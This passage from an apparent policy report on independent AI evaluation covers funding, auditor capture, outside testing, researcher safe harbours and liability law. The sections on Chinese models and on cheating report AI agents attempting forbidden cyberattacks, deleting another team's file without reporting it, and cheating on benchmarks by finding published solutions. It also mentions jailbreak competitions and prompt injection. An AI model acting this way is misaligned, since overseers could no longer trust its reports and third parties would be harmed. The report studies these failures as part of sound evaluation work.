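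The fund might run short of evaluators before it runs short of money. Thirty large projects would need 60 evaluators working full time, while METR has about 35 employees in total. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the field of specialist auditors as still at an early stage, with all of its organisations in the United States and Britain. The fund might do better to spend more on training and new entrants in its early years.

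The reserve would pay for the kind of checking that Gujarat dropped. Repeating a fifth of the 30 large projects would cost $6 million and leave $6 million for incidents and retests. Under Kalkar and colleagues' rules, this money is released in response to documented evidence or risk triggers, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators can veto its use. Without these rules, an administrator short of money would be tempted to cut repeat evaluations first, because nobody would notice they were missing.

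The example also shows why a voluntary fund is fragile. If company A left, the fund would shrink from $60 million to $20 million, so its managers would have good reason to keep A happy. A legal duty to pay removes that threat, although A could still lobby for a lower rate. The main advantage of a levy is that it would keep funding work that donors find dull and companies don't welcome. Raising more money is a weaker reason for one, since METR alone raised more than $60 million in six months, though donors may spread their commitments over several years.

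### Government testing and grants

Governments can also pay for evaluation. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford, compares four ways to develop a new test. A government institute such as AISI can write it alone, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of companies but is expensive. The institute can hire outside experts to help write it, which adds their knowledge but requires more coordination. It can give grants to independent groups, which encourages experiments and replication but makes quality harder to control. Or the AI company can write the test itself, which brings the most expertise but also the worst conflict of interest.

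The memo offers eight criteria for choosing between them. Four concern the risk: the subject expertise the test needs, whether it involves classified information, how urgent it is, and how strongly the people writing the test want to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs to develop, what technical skill it takes, and how easily others can check that it works. A government would first use these criteria to rule out anyone who can't do the job. Among the rest, it would look for speed and for independence in proportion to the danger.

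Thurnherr and colleagues argue, for example, that a government institute should write tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because these may need classified information and deep access to the model. A study of whether a model helps novices use public information about biology needs neither. Governments could fund several outside groups to design such studies, and perhaps require companies to develop some tests too, provided officials can verify them. The same goes for tests of cyber misuse that use only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

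The criteria sometimes conflict. Writing a test of a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents takes inside knowledge, which is a reason to involve the company, but the company also has the most to gain from an easy test. Its staff could help write the test, while an outsider paid from the common fund sets the pass mark.

Esposito and Zhang expect private test makers to invest too little in evaluation, so they call for sustained public or quasi-public investment, with independent governance and protected pools of unused questions. But public budgets can also shrink, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn against letting a government institute become a single point of failure. They suggest that institutes negotiate model access for outside evaluators, so that the evaluators depend less on contracts with the companies.

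### How capture would show

An evaluator, or the body that pays it, is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it is supposed to check. Capture rarely involves an open bribe, so an official or funder has to look for patterns.

| Who pays | Signs of capture |
|---|---|
| The company under test | It replaces evaluators soon after critical reports, and the replacements are milder |
| Donors | Evaluators avoid companies in which their largest donors hold shares |
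| A voluntary fund | Contributions fall after bad findings, or new entry rules exclude known critics |
| A compulsory fund | The reserve goes unspent after serious incidents, or companies' objections mostly remove the strictest evaluators |
| A government institute | Reports become rarer or vaguer while testing continues, and senior staff leave for companies they tested |
| Grants | The same groups win every round, and nobody receives money to repeat their work |

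None of these patterns proves capture. A company may replace a critical evaluator because its work was poor, for example.

Gujarat's auditors left clearer evidence, because their readings clustered just below the legal limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. Evaluators' scores might cluster in the same way below a danger threshold. Suppose 14 results fall within five points of a threshold, 12 below it and two above. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least 12 falling below would be about 0.6%.

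The cluster could still have an innocent cause, since a developer may have strengthened its safeguards until the model just passed. Repeating the tests would help settle the question. In Gujarat, the back-checks showed that actual pollution was typically higher than the auditors had reported.

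## Testing models without the developer's help

Access agreements and evaluation funds mostly depend on the company's cooperation. Once a model is on sale or free to download, outsiders can test it without permission, and the developer can't edit their report. But outsiders can test only what the company has released.

### What a released model reveals

Testers can use a website or a paid programming interface (API) to check what an ordinary customer would get, including which tasks the model completes, how often it refuses, and whether it treats some groups of people worse than others. Much of the outside evidence on bias and offensive content requires only this access. Testers who can download the model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing, study its inner workings, and keep a copy so that others can repeat the test years later.

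| Question | Public interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| What can the released model do? | Yes, with safeguards on | Yes, with safeguards on or removed |
| How dangerous is it without safeguards? | Only if testers can get round them | Yes |
| What was it trained on? | Seldom | Seldom |
| How did unreleased versions behave? | No | No |
| How does the company use it internally? | No | No |

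*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a request to a closed model fails, testers may not know whether a filter blocked it, the model refused, or the website cut off the answer. The company can also change or retire the model, and then nobody can repeat the test.

Two investigations of OpenAI's models relied on access that outsiders lack. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran before the model's release and with its cyber filters off. Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. After the Hugging Face incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied internal records of over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,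 2026). They could study these records only because OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days.

### Tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek publishes few safety results, but anyone can download its models. For *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR tested a copy hosted by another company and found the model about as capable of dangerous autonomous work as the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) covered 76 tasks and found that the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the frontier but 5 to 28 times cheaper to run.

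In June 2025 METR compared four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model attempted each of 131 tasks eight times. METR used the results to estimate each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated 31 minutes for the newest DeepSeek model and 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which was released six weeks earlier. These estimates are rough, with ranges of 13 to 64 minutes for DeepSeek and 46 to 169 for o3. METR spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance out of each model, less than it had spent on some others, so the Chinese models may be more capable than these results suggest.

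METR's *Evaluation reports* page lists 11 reports from September 2024 to November 2025. Only three had no company involvement, and all three were about Chinese open-weight models.

Governments have tested newer Chinese models. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. Because a low score may only mean that an outside tester set the model up badly, CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. Any outside tester could run the same check.

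The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a test of writing attacks against the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

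For this comparison, the institutes switched off the filters that ordinary users of the American models face. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary user who wants help with hacking might therefore find the weaker Chinese model more useful than a stronger American one. The results are preliminary because the way the institutes had to host Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests.

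A government tester may have its own interests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, praising the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". That framing is a reason to look closely at which tests CAISI chose. But CAISI's 2026 report found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, an unwelcome result for American companies.

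### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan tests models from many companies in the same way, whether or not those companies publish their own results. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking (cheating) on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

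| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom is far too big to be chance, but small differences mean little because the margins of error are wide. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models from the same company also vary a lot, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer needs the figure for a particular model.

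A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The cheating rates depend on Gray Swan's definition. UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

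Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and readers should know this when OpenAI's models top the ranking. None of this shows that the results are biased, but outsiders can't easily check because the test items are private.

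### Bans, lawsuits and computer-misuse law

To test whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher usually has to ask it to. The leading companies' terms of service forbid such requests, even from researchers who want to report any problems they find. A company can sue a researcher for breach of contract or close their account, which also ends their other work with its models. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

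The threat affects research even when companies don't act on it. Longpre et al. draw on their own and colleagues' experience to describe researchers who choose milder subjects, wait for someone else to go first, or share a serious finding only with friends. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but applicants with contacts at the company seem to do better.

In the United States, researchers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the act for good-faith security research. The policy covers the search for security flaws, but it isn't clear whether that includes testing if a chatbot gives racist answers or dangerous medical advice. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

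People who run downloaded weights on their own computers avoid most of these problems. They have no account to lose and don't enter anyone else's system, though the model's licence may still restrict what they can do.

### Safe harbours for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue can still end a project by closing an account.

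The obvious objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits approve accounts in advance, or give suspended researchers an explanation and a fair appeal. Advance approval keeps out more impostors, but it may exclude skilled people who don't belong to an institution. Anyone can appeal, but only after the suspension has interrupted their work.

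A company's safe harbour also can't bind prosecutors or protect someone who breaks into a third party's computers. A protected account may still have the same filters as every other customer's, so the researcher would learn little more about how the model behaves without them.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Some paid people who found security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to broader safety research. Several of them had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

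HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It sets out standard authorisation and legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. HackerOne's earlier version for ordinary software became widely used. The AI version helps researchers only when they test the systems of organisations that adopt it. Before starting, researchers should check whether a company's current policy covers safety as well as security, and whether it protects their accounts.

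### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. AI makes this harder, because one trick may get past the safeguards of many companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that researchers often didn't know which to use. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations.

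The leading developers have gone further on flaw reporting than on safe harbours. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have reporting channels, but each channel covers only the company's own systems and doesn't accept every kind of problem. Google, for instance, defines four types of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three through its main programme. Of the three companies, only Anthropic accepts anonymous reports.

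FLARE-AI is also the name of the free reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts, including staff at all three companies. A researcher fills in one form with six required fields, and the system produces a standard report that they can download or send to several developers, security centres and incident databases at once. Today, a researcher who finds a new trick that works on four companies' models may have to fill in four different forms, and a company they leave out may never hear of the problem.

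A single form can't make a company fix anything, and helping to design it doesn't commit companies to act on reports. The form also can't remove the danger of handling material that is illegal to possess for any reason, such as sexual images of children. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave people filing reports guidance on such material.

### Access as a legal right

European researchers who study social media have stronger legal rights. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act entitles vetted researchers to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, and what platforms do about them.

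A national regulator decides who qualifies for access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. A platform can object if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

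The Digital Services Act gives researchers access to internal information but no general permission to attack a system. It covers an AI model only as part of a platform or search engine that it regulates. A similar right for AI could let vetted researchers study samples of conversations or records of how a company's own staff use its agents, which are not available through the public interface. Journalists and independent testers would probably still need a safe harbour, which would let them test a model without punishment but give them no internal information.

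### Sharing tools and costs

Few universities or small developers could afford to build something like The Last Ones, but they can reuse other people's work. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 with a standard agent from Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on browser attacks using a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. AISI's simulations of Astra used Petri, a tool in which AI models simulate the whole computer environment, so nobody has to build a real network or put a real system at risk.

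Shared tools also make results easier to compare. If a small developer and a university use the same tasks, agent and token limit, a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the models. A common data format such as Every Eval Ever lets them pool the results.

Countries can save effort by testing models jointly. If six countries each tested the same ten models separately, they would run 60 evaluations in total. If they divided up the models, two countries could test each one and the total would be only 20. A country with no frontier developer can also contribute skills that the big laboratories lack. Outside researchers have found, for example, that some safeguards fail in less common languages, which local speakers are best placed to test.

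Public competitions are another cheap source of tests. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024, with a little over $1 million in prizes. Participants tried to break 147 models over 8.5 million conversations. In the latest competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 6% chance of breaking the most resistant model and a 91% chance of breaking the least resistant.

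Even when the software is free, computing power costs money. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run DeepSeek V4. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free API credits in their investigation. A university doing similar work without the company's help would have to find that money itself.

### When companies and models game the tests

A developer can train its model on a public test, or publish results only from tests on which the model does well. DeepSeek's own report suggested that V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, using tests it had fixed in advance, found V4 closer to an American model released eight months earlier. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished programming test, V4 scored 44% and Opus scored 60%.

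DeepSeek may have trained for the public tests, but the figures don't prove it. The hidden tests may measure different skills, and any company would prefer to report its best results.

A model can also cheat during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from a public hacking benchmark. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Without those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Telling the models not to cheat, and spelling out the consequences, reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. Evaluators therefore have to check the logs for cheating as well as count the passes.

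Flaws in the tests often make cheating possible. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives test designers a checklist based on eight kinds of flaw that had recurred in past cases.

Keeping a test private helps prevent models from being trained on its questions, but less than it might seem. When an outsider tests a closed model through its public interface, every question passes through the developer's servers, and the developer could save the questions and train on them unless its terms forbid it. Testers who download a model and run it themselves don't have this problem. Keeping the questions private also means that readers can't check whether they measure what the test's owner says they do.

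### A simulation of public and private tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by researchers at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, simulates what happens when test owners hide their questions. Each month for 40 months, six invented AI companies divide their budgets among research, safety and product development. Their models have different levels of ability in six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Thirteen tests weight these areas differently, and 51 customer groups need different mixes of them. Funders, the media and a regulator react to events.

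The researchers measured the gap between each test's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that test. They compared a version of the simulation in which every test was public with one in which every test was private. In the private version, the hidden questions measured a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. They ran each version 50 times with companies that followed fixed rules and 10 times with language models making the strategic decisions.

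In the runs with language models, hiding the questions narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 tests and widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, hiding the questions narrowed the gap on nine tests.

A simplified version of the clinical test shows how keeping questions private can make a score more misleading. Suppose the public test gives 65% of the weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A model that scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning gets 57 overall. If the hidden questions happen to weight the two equally, the model gets 60. Doctors find the model no more useful, so the hidden test overstates its usefulness even more than the public one did.

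As a check, the researchers also hid the questions without changing what they measured. Each gap then widened in 40–70% of runs, so the consistent pattern disappeared. The effect seems to have come from the change in what the tests measured rather than from secrecy.

The simulation suggests what to look for in real tests but can't show that the effect occurs in them. The researchers decided what each test measured, what customers wanted and how the hidden questions differed. In the fixed-rule runs, the clinical and legal gaps never widened with another set of opening tests. When the researchers counted only customers who cared most about safety, the result reversed for four of the 13 tests. The changed weights explained 93–96% of the effect in the fixed-rule runs, so the companies' reactions to secrecy hardly mattered. The researchers also couldn't compare their results with a real market,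 because there is none in which the same tests were public in one version and private in another.

The owner of a real hidden test could check for this problem by having an outside expert sort the public and hidden questions by the skill they require. If 65% of the public questions but only 50% of the hidden ones depend on medical knowledge, the owner can rebalance the hidden set or publish a separate score for each skill.

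## Rewarding companies that test and publish

Outsiders can test a released model without permission, but they need the company's help to see much else. A company has more reason to help if it gets something in return, such as a stronger defence in court, cheaper insurance, a contract or a better reputation.

### Connecticut's evidence rule

In May 2026 Connecticut's legislature passed HB 5222, an act on many subjects that includes a reward for testing. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a voluntary pilot programme from October 2027 to March 2031. A company can ask one of them to check whether its model follows best practice for preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms.

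A company sued over an injury or property damage caused by its model can use its verification as evidence, but only if the lawsuit concerns a risk the verification covered. For example, if an IVO checked how a tutoring chatbot responds to suicidal users, the verification would not help in a lawsuit over the chatbot giving a child instructions for a dangerous chemistry experiment. A company also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO in an important way or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

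This reward is modest. A jury can give the verification as little weight as it likes, and the company can't use it at all against the attorney general or a state agency. According to an official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), verification creates no presumption or defence in those cases. The act doesn't create one in private lawsuits either. The rule also excludes privacy claims that involve no injury or property damage, even though an IVO may check for privacy harms.

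The act doesn't specify who pays the IVOs, but the companies that want verification presumably will. The rule should appeal most to companies that already expect injury claims, such as makers of companion chatbots or medical software. It offers less to a developer whose main worry is that a stranger will misuse its model, because victims may find it hard to sue the developer anyway.

Under the Connecticut act, each IVO proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department then decides whether to approve the IVO. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, describes these standards as set by the state, but two IVOs could set different levels for the same risk, and a company could choose the less strict one. The department can remove an IVO if a serious flaw in its methods lets a verified model cause the kind of harm that the IVO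 was meant to prevent.

Companies must take part in a way that is "transparent to the public", but the act doesn't require them to publish their scores. The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. Injury lawsuits often take longer than that, so the evaluation may come before any jury has considered a verification.

### How California's offer shrank

California's SB 813 originally offered a much bigger reward. The table shows what successive versions offered a company whose model had passed an approved check or, in the last two versions, had been audited.

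| Version | Benefit in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence |
| January 2026 | None |
| July 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
| Enacted September 2026 | The same |

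The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the protection in the bill's first version "near total immunity". It would have covered businesses that used a certified model as well as the developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the developer liable. Businesses would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the bodies that issued the certificates.

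The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, responded by replacing the defence with the presumption and limiting it to developers. The bill then stalled in committee in May 2025, according to the legislation tracker Plural Policy. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises each draft and shows that the presumption was gone when the bill returned in January 2026. Business groups still opposed the bill, but for a different reason. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the new version "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

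That summer's version offered a different reward. A state commission would have written two levels of voluntary standard, and a company could have shown that it went well beyond the law's requirements by meeting the higher one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every industry. The committee added the "relevant to, but not conclusive of" clause, which the final act kept. The act dropped the commission and both levels, so a company that far exceeds the minimum has no official way to prove it.

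Under the enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use an IVO. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as one. IVOs can accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

The clause on lawsuits applies to a company that has undergone an audit, whether or not it passed. A company could cite an audit that found serious problems, although the other side would presumably ask to see the findings. IVOs must report each year on their methods and changes to their funding, but not on what their audits found. California therefore gives companies a small reward for testing but none for publishing the results.

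### When the reward is worth taking

The same reward can attract one developer and not another. Suppose Company A runs an app that answers medical questions and expects to pay $20 million a year in injury claims, while Company B sells a programming model and expects to pay $3 million. B has more to lose than A by publishing its test results, because they would show rivals how far ahead it is. Suppose also that verification reduces each company's expected claims by 10%.

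| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on claims | $2 million | $0.3 million |
| Evaluator's fee | −$0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Disclosure cost | −$0.8 million | −$2 million |
| Net result | $0.7 million gain | $2.2 million loss |

A takes the offer and B doesn't. To bring B in through liability protection alone, the state would have to cut B's expected claims by more than 83% (2.5 ÷ 3), which is close to immunity. B would need much less protection if its disclosure cost were lower. If B could show the sensitive details only to the evaluator and publish a summary, that cost might fall to $200,000, and cutting its expected claims by about 23% would be enough.

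Nobody yet knows how much the Connecticut or California rule will save a company. As the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when they opposed SB 813, courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards, so the saving may be well below 10%.

### Whether protection makes companies careless

The main objection to liability protection is that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that a certified company would do just enough to keep its certificate. Certifying bodies that compete for customers might also lower their standards.

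The size of the liability discount affects whether Company B has a financial reason to make its model safer. Suppose B's $3 million in expected claims comes from a 3% chance each year of a $100 million judgment. B could spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the chance to 1%, saving $2 million in expected claims. With a 10% discount, the safeguard would still save B $1.8 million, more than it costs. With an 83% discount, it would save only about $340,000, so B would do better not to buy it. The safeguard costs more than it saves once the discount passes 50%.

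Supporters of protection can reply that an IVO could make the safeguard a condition of verification. Connecticut's rule does something similar by denying the benefit to a company that ignores a required correction. This works if the IVO knows about the problem, but less well if the problem appears after the check or only the company's engineers have noticed it.

Fear of liability can also discourage testing, and some protection for companies that test could offset this. That is a good argument for letting a court consider a verification, but not for letting a certificate block a lawsuit. The objection is strong against SB 813's first version and fairly weak against the two enacted laws. Those laws may instead offer too little to attract any companies. Connecticut's evaluation may cover how many companies took part, which would help show whether they do.

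Kalkar and colleagues note that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would also protect the evaluators, or IVOs, from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. More organisations might then be willing to do the work, but people harmed by a careless evaluation would have little chance of suing the evaluator successfully.

### Insurance

An insurer can reward testing without a new law by charging less to customers whose AI systems do well in safety tests. Suppose a business that uses an AI customer-service agent has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim. The expected loss is $100,000, and the insurer might charge $150,000 to cover its costs and profit. If good test results meant that the chance was only 1%, the expected loss would fall to $50,000 and the insurer could charge $75,000.

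Some insurers already use tests in this way. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits.

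Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI claims from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies. These exclusions could indirectly encourage testing, since a business that loses its ordinary cover for AI claims may have to buy a specialist policy and submit to the insurer's checks, though it could also go without cover.

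Insurers have few past claims to help them work out how much a good test result should lower a customer's premium. If 100 customers with good test results each have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, there is a 37% chance that none will. If the tests are useless and each customer's chance is actually 2%, there is still a 13% chance of no claims. To distinguish the two rates reliably, an insurer would need a year of data on roughly 2,300 customers at each rate. By then, many customers would probably be using a newer model.

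A flaw in one popular AI model could also affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas an insurer that covers house fires can spread its risk across many towns. Insurers may respond by capping what they pay for AI losses, which weakens their incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. If a policy pays at most $10 million, a $1 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $10 million one.

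Insurance is most likely to influence small suppliers whose customers require them to be insured, and businesses that use other companies' models. The largest developers can bear many losses themselves, and may need more cover than insurers will sell. Insurers have no particular reason to make results public. They reward a company for reducing the claims the policy would pay, which it could do through better contracts or a quicker legal response as well as a safer model.

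### Contracts that ask for results

Even more simply, buyers can refuse to buy a model without test results. The supplier pays for the tests and may pass on the cost in its price. Governments are especially well placed to refuse because, unlike most businesses, they have a responsibility to protect people who never use the product from being harmed by it.

In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to request information such as model or system cards when they buy large language models. The aim was to prevent ideological bias, so a supplier could satisfy the request without showing how well its model resists misuse by criminals.

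California considered broader purchasing rules. A 2024 bill, SB 892, would have barred state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state adopted a purchasing standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, citing delays and higher costs for critical projects. Under the January 2026 draft of SB 813, a commission would have used standards developed through IVOs to advise agencies that buy AI, but the final act contains no such role. The Senate Judiciary Committee had earlier suggested that procurement officers' trust might be enough of a reward without any legal protection.

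Private buyers can ask for evidence too, and some ask suppliers for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate shows that the company has procedures for handling risk, but it does not rate the model itself. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a verification apply only to a particular version of a model and a particular use. A buyer that wants AI to screen job applicants should not rely on a check of how well the same model drafts emails.

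If a contract requires only "a system card", a supplier can meet the requirement with a vague one. The buyer will learn more if it names the tests, asks for results on the version it is buying, and requires new results after major updates. If it wants the public to benefit, it should also require the supplier to publish the results. These conditions will influence companies that want the contract, but a developer that sells mainly to consumers can ignore them. They may also favour large suppliers, unless the buyer pays for some of the tests or accepts results from tests that suppliers share.

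### Seals and rankings

A good reputation can win a company customers and recruits without a law or a contract. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes Connecticut's verifications as "seals of approval", and for many companies the seal may matter more than the evidence rule. Fathom's polling, which Kalkar and colleagues cite, found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, but that doesn't show they would pay more for a verified product. A seal may also mislead customers if a company advertises it for a whole brand when the IVO checked only one version.

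Public rankings usually require little from companies beyond staff time to answer questions, while a non-profit or university pays for the research. They put the most pressure on well-known companies, but a company that wants only to avoid last place can do so with poor results as long as another company does worse. The pressure therefore falls whenever a weaker company joins the list.

The AI Safety Index suggests that a company can rise in a ranking without improving. Alibaba Cloud's D- was the lowest grade in the previous edition, but the same grade now puts it above three companies. Only Meta improved. The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't show lasting improvement either.

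These grades don't show what the companies were aiming for, and xAI, whose grade fell to an F, may not have cared much about avoiding last place. Still, two editions with almost no improvement are poor evidence that ranking companies against one another makes them test more.

A ranking that gives points for policies, signatures or completed surveys can reward appearances. It would do more to encourage testing if it also set a fixed standard, such as publishing pre-mitigation results and the test method for every major release. A company in the middle of the list would then fail until it published both, even if its rivals did worse.

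## Requiring tests and reports by law

Rewards influence only the companies that want them, while a law can bind the others. By December 2026, the European Union, China and California had rules in force for AI developers. New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect later, and Congress was considering a bill that would override the three state laws. Most of these rules require companies to report on safety, but few directly require testing.

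### The rules as they stand

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Parts of that law start in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed, sets out the audits and penalties.

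The federal proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) calls the first comprehensive federal framework for AI proposed in Congress. A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, and in November Kalkar and colleagues still listed the FRONTIER Act as a proposal. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though members can reintroduce it.

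The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter explains what those duties involve. China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which date from August 2023.

Several of these laws define coverage by the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) that a company used to train its model.

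| Rules | Status | Who has the main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
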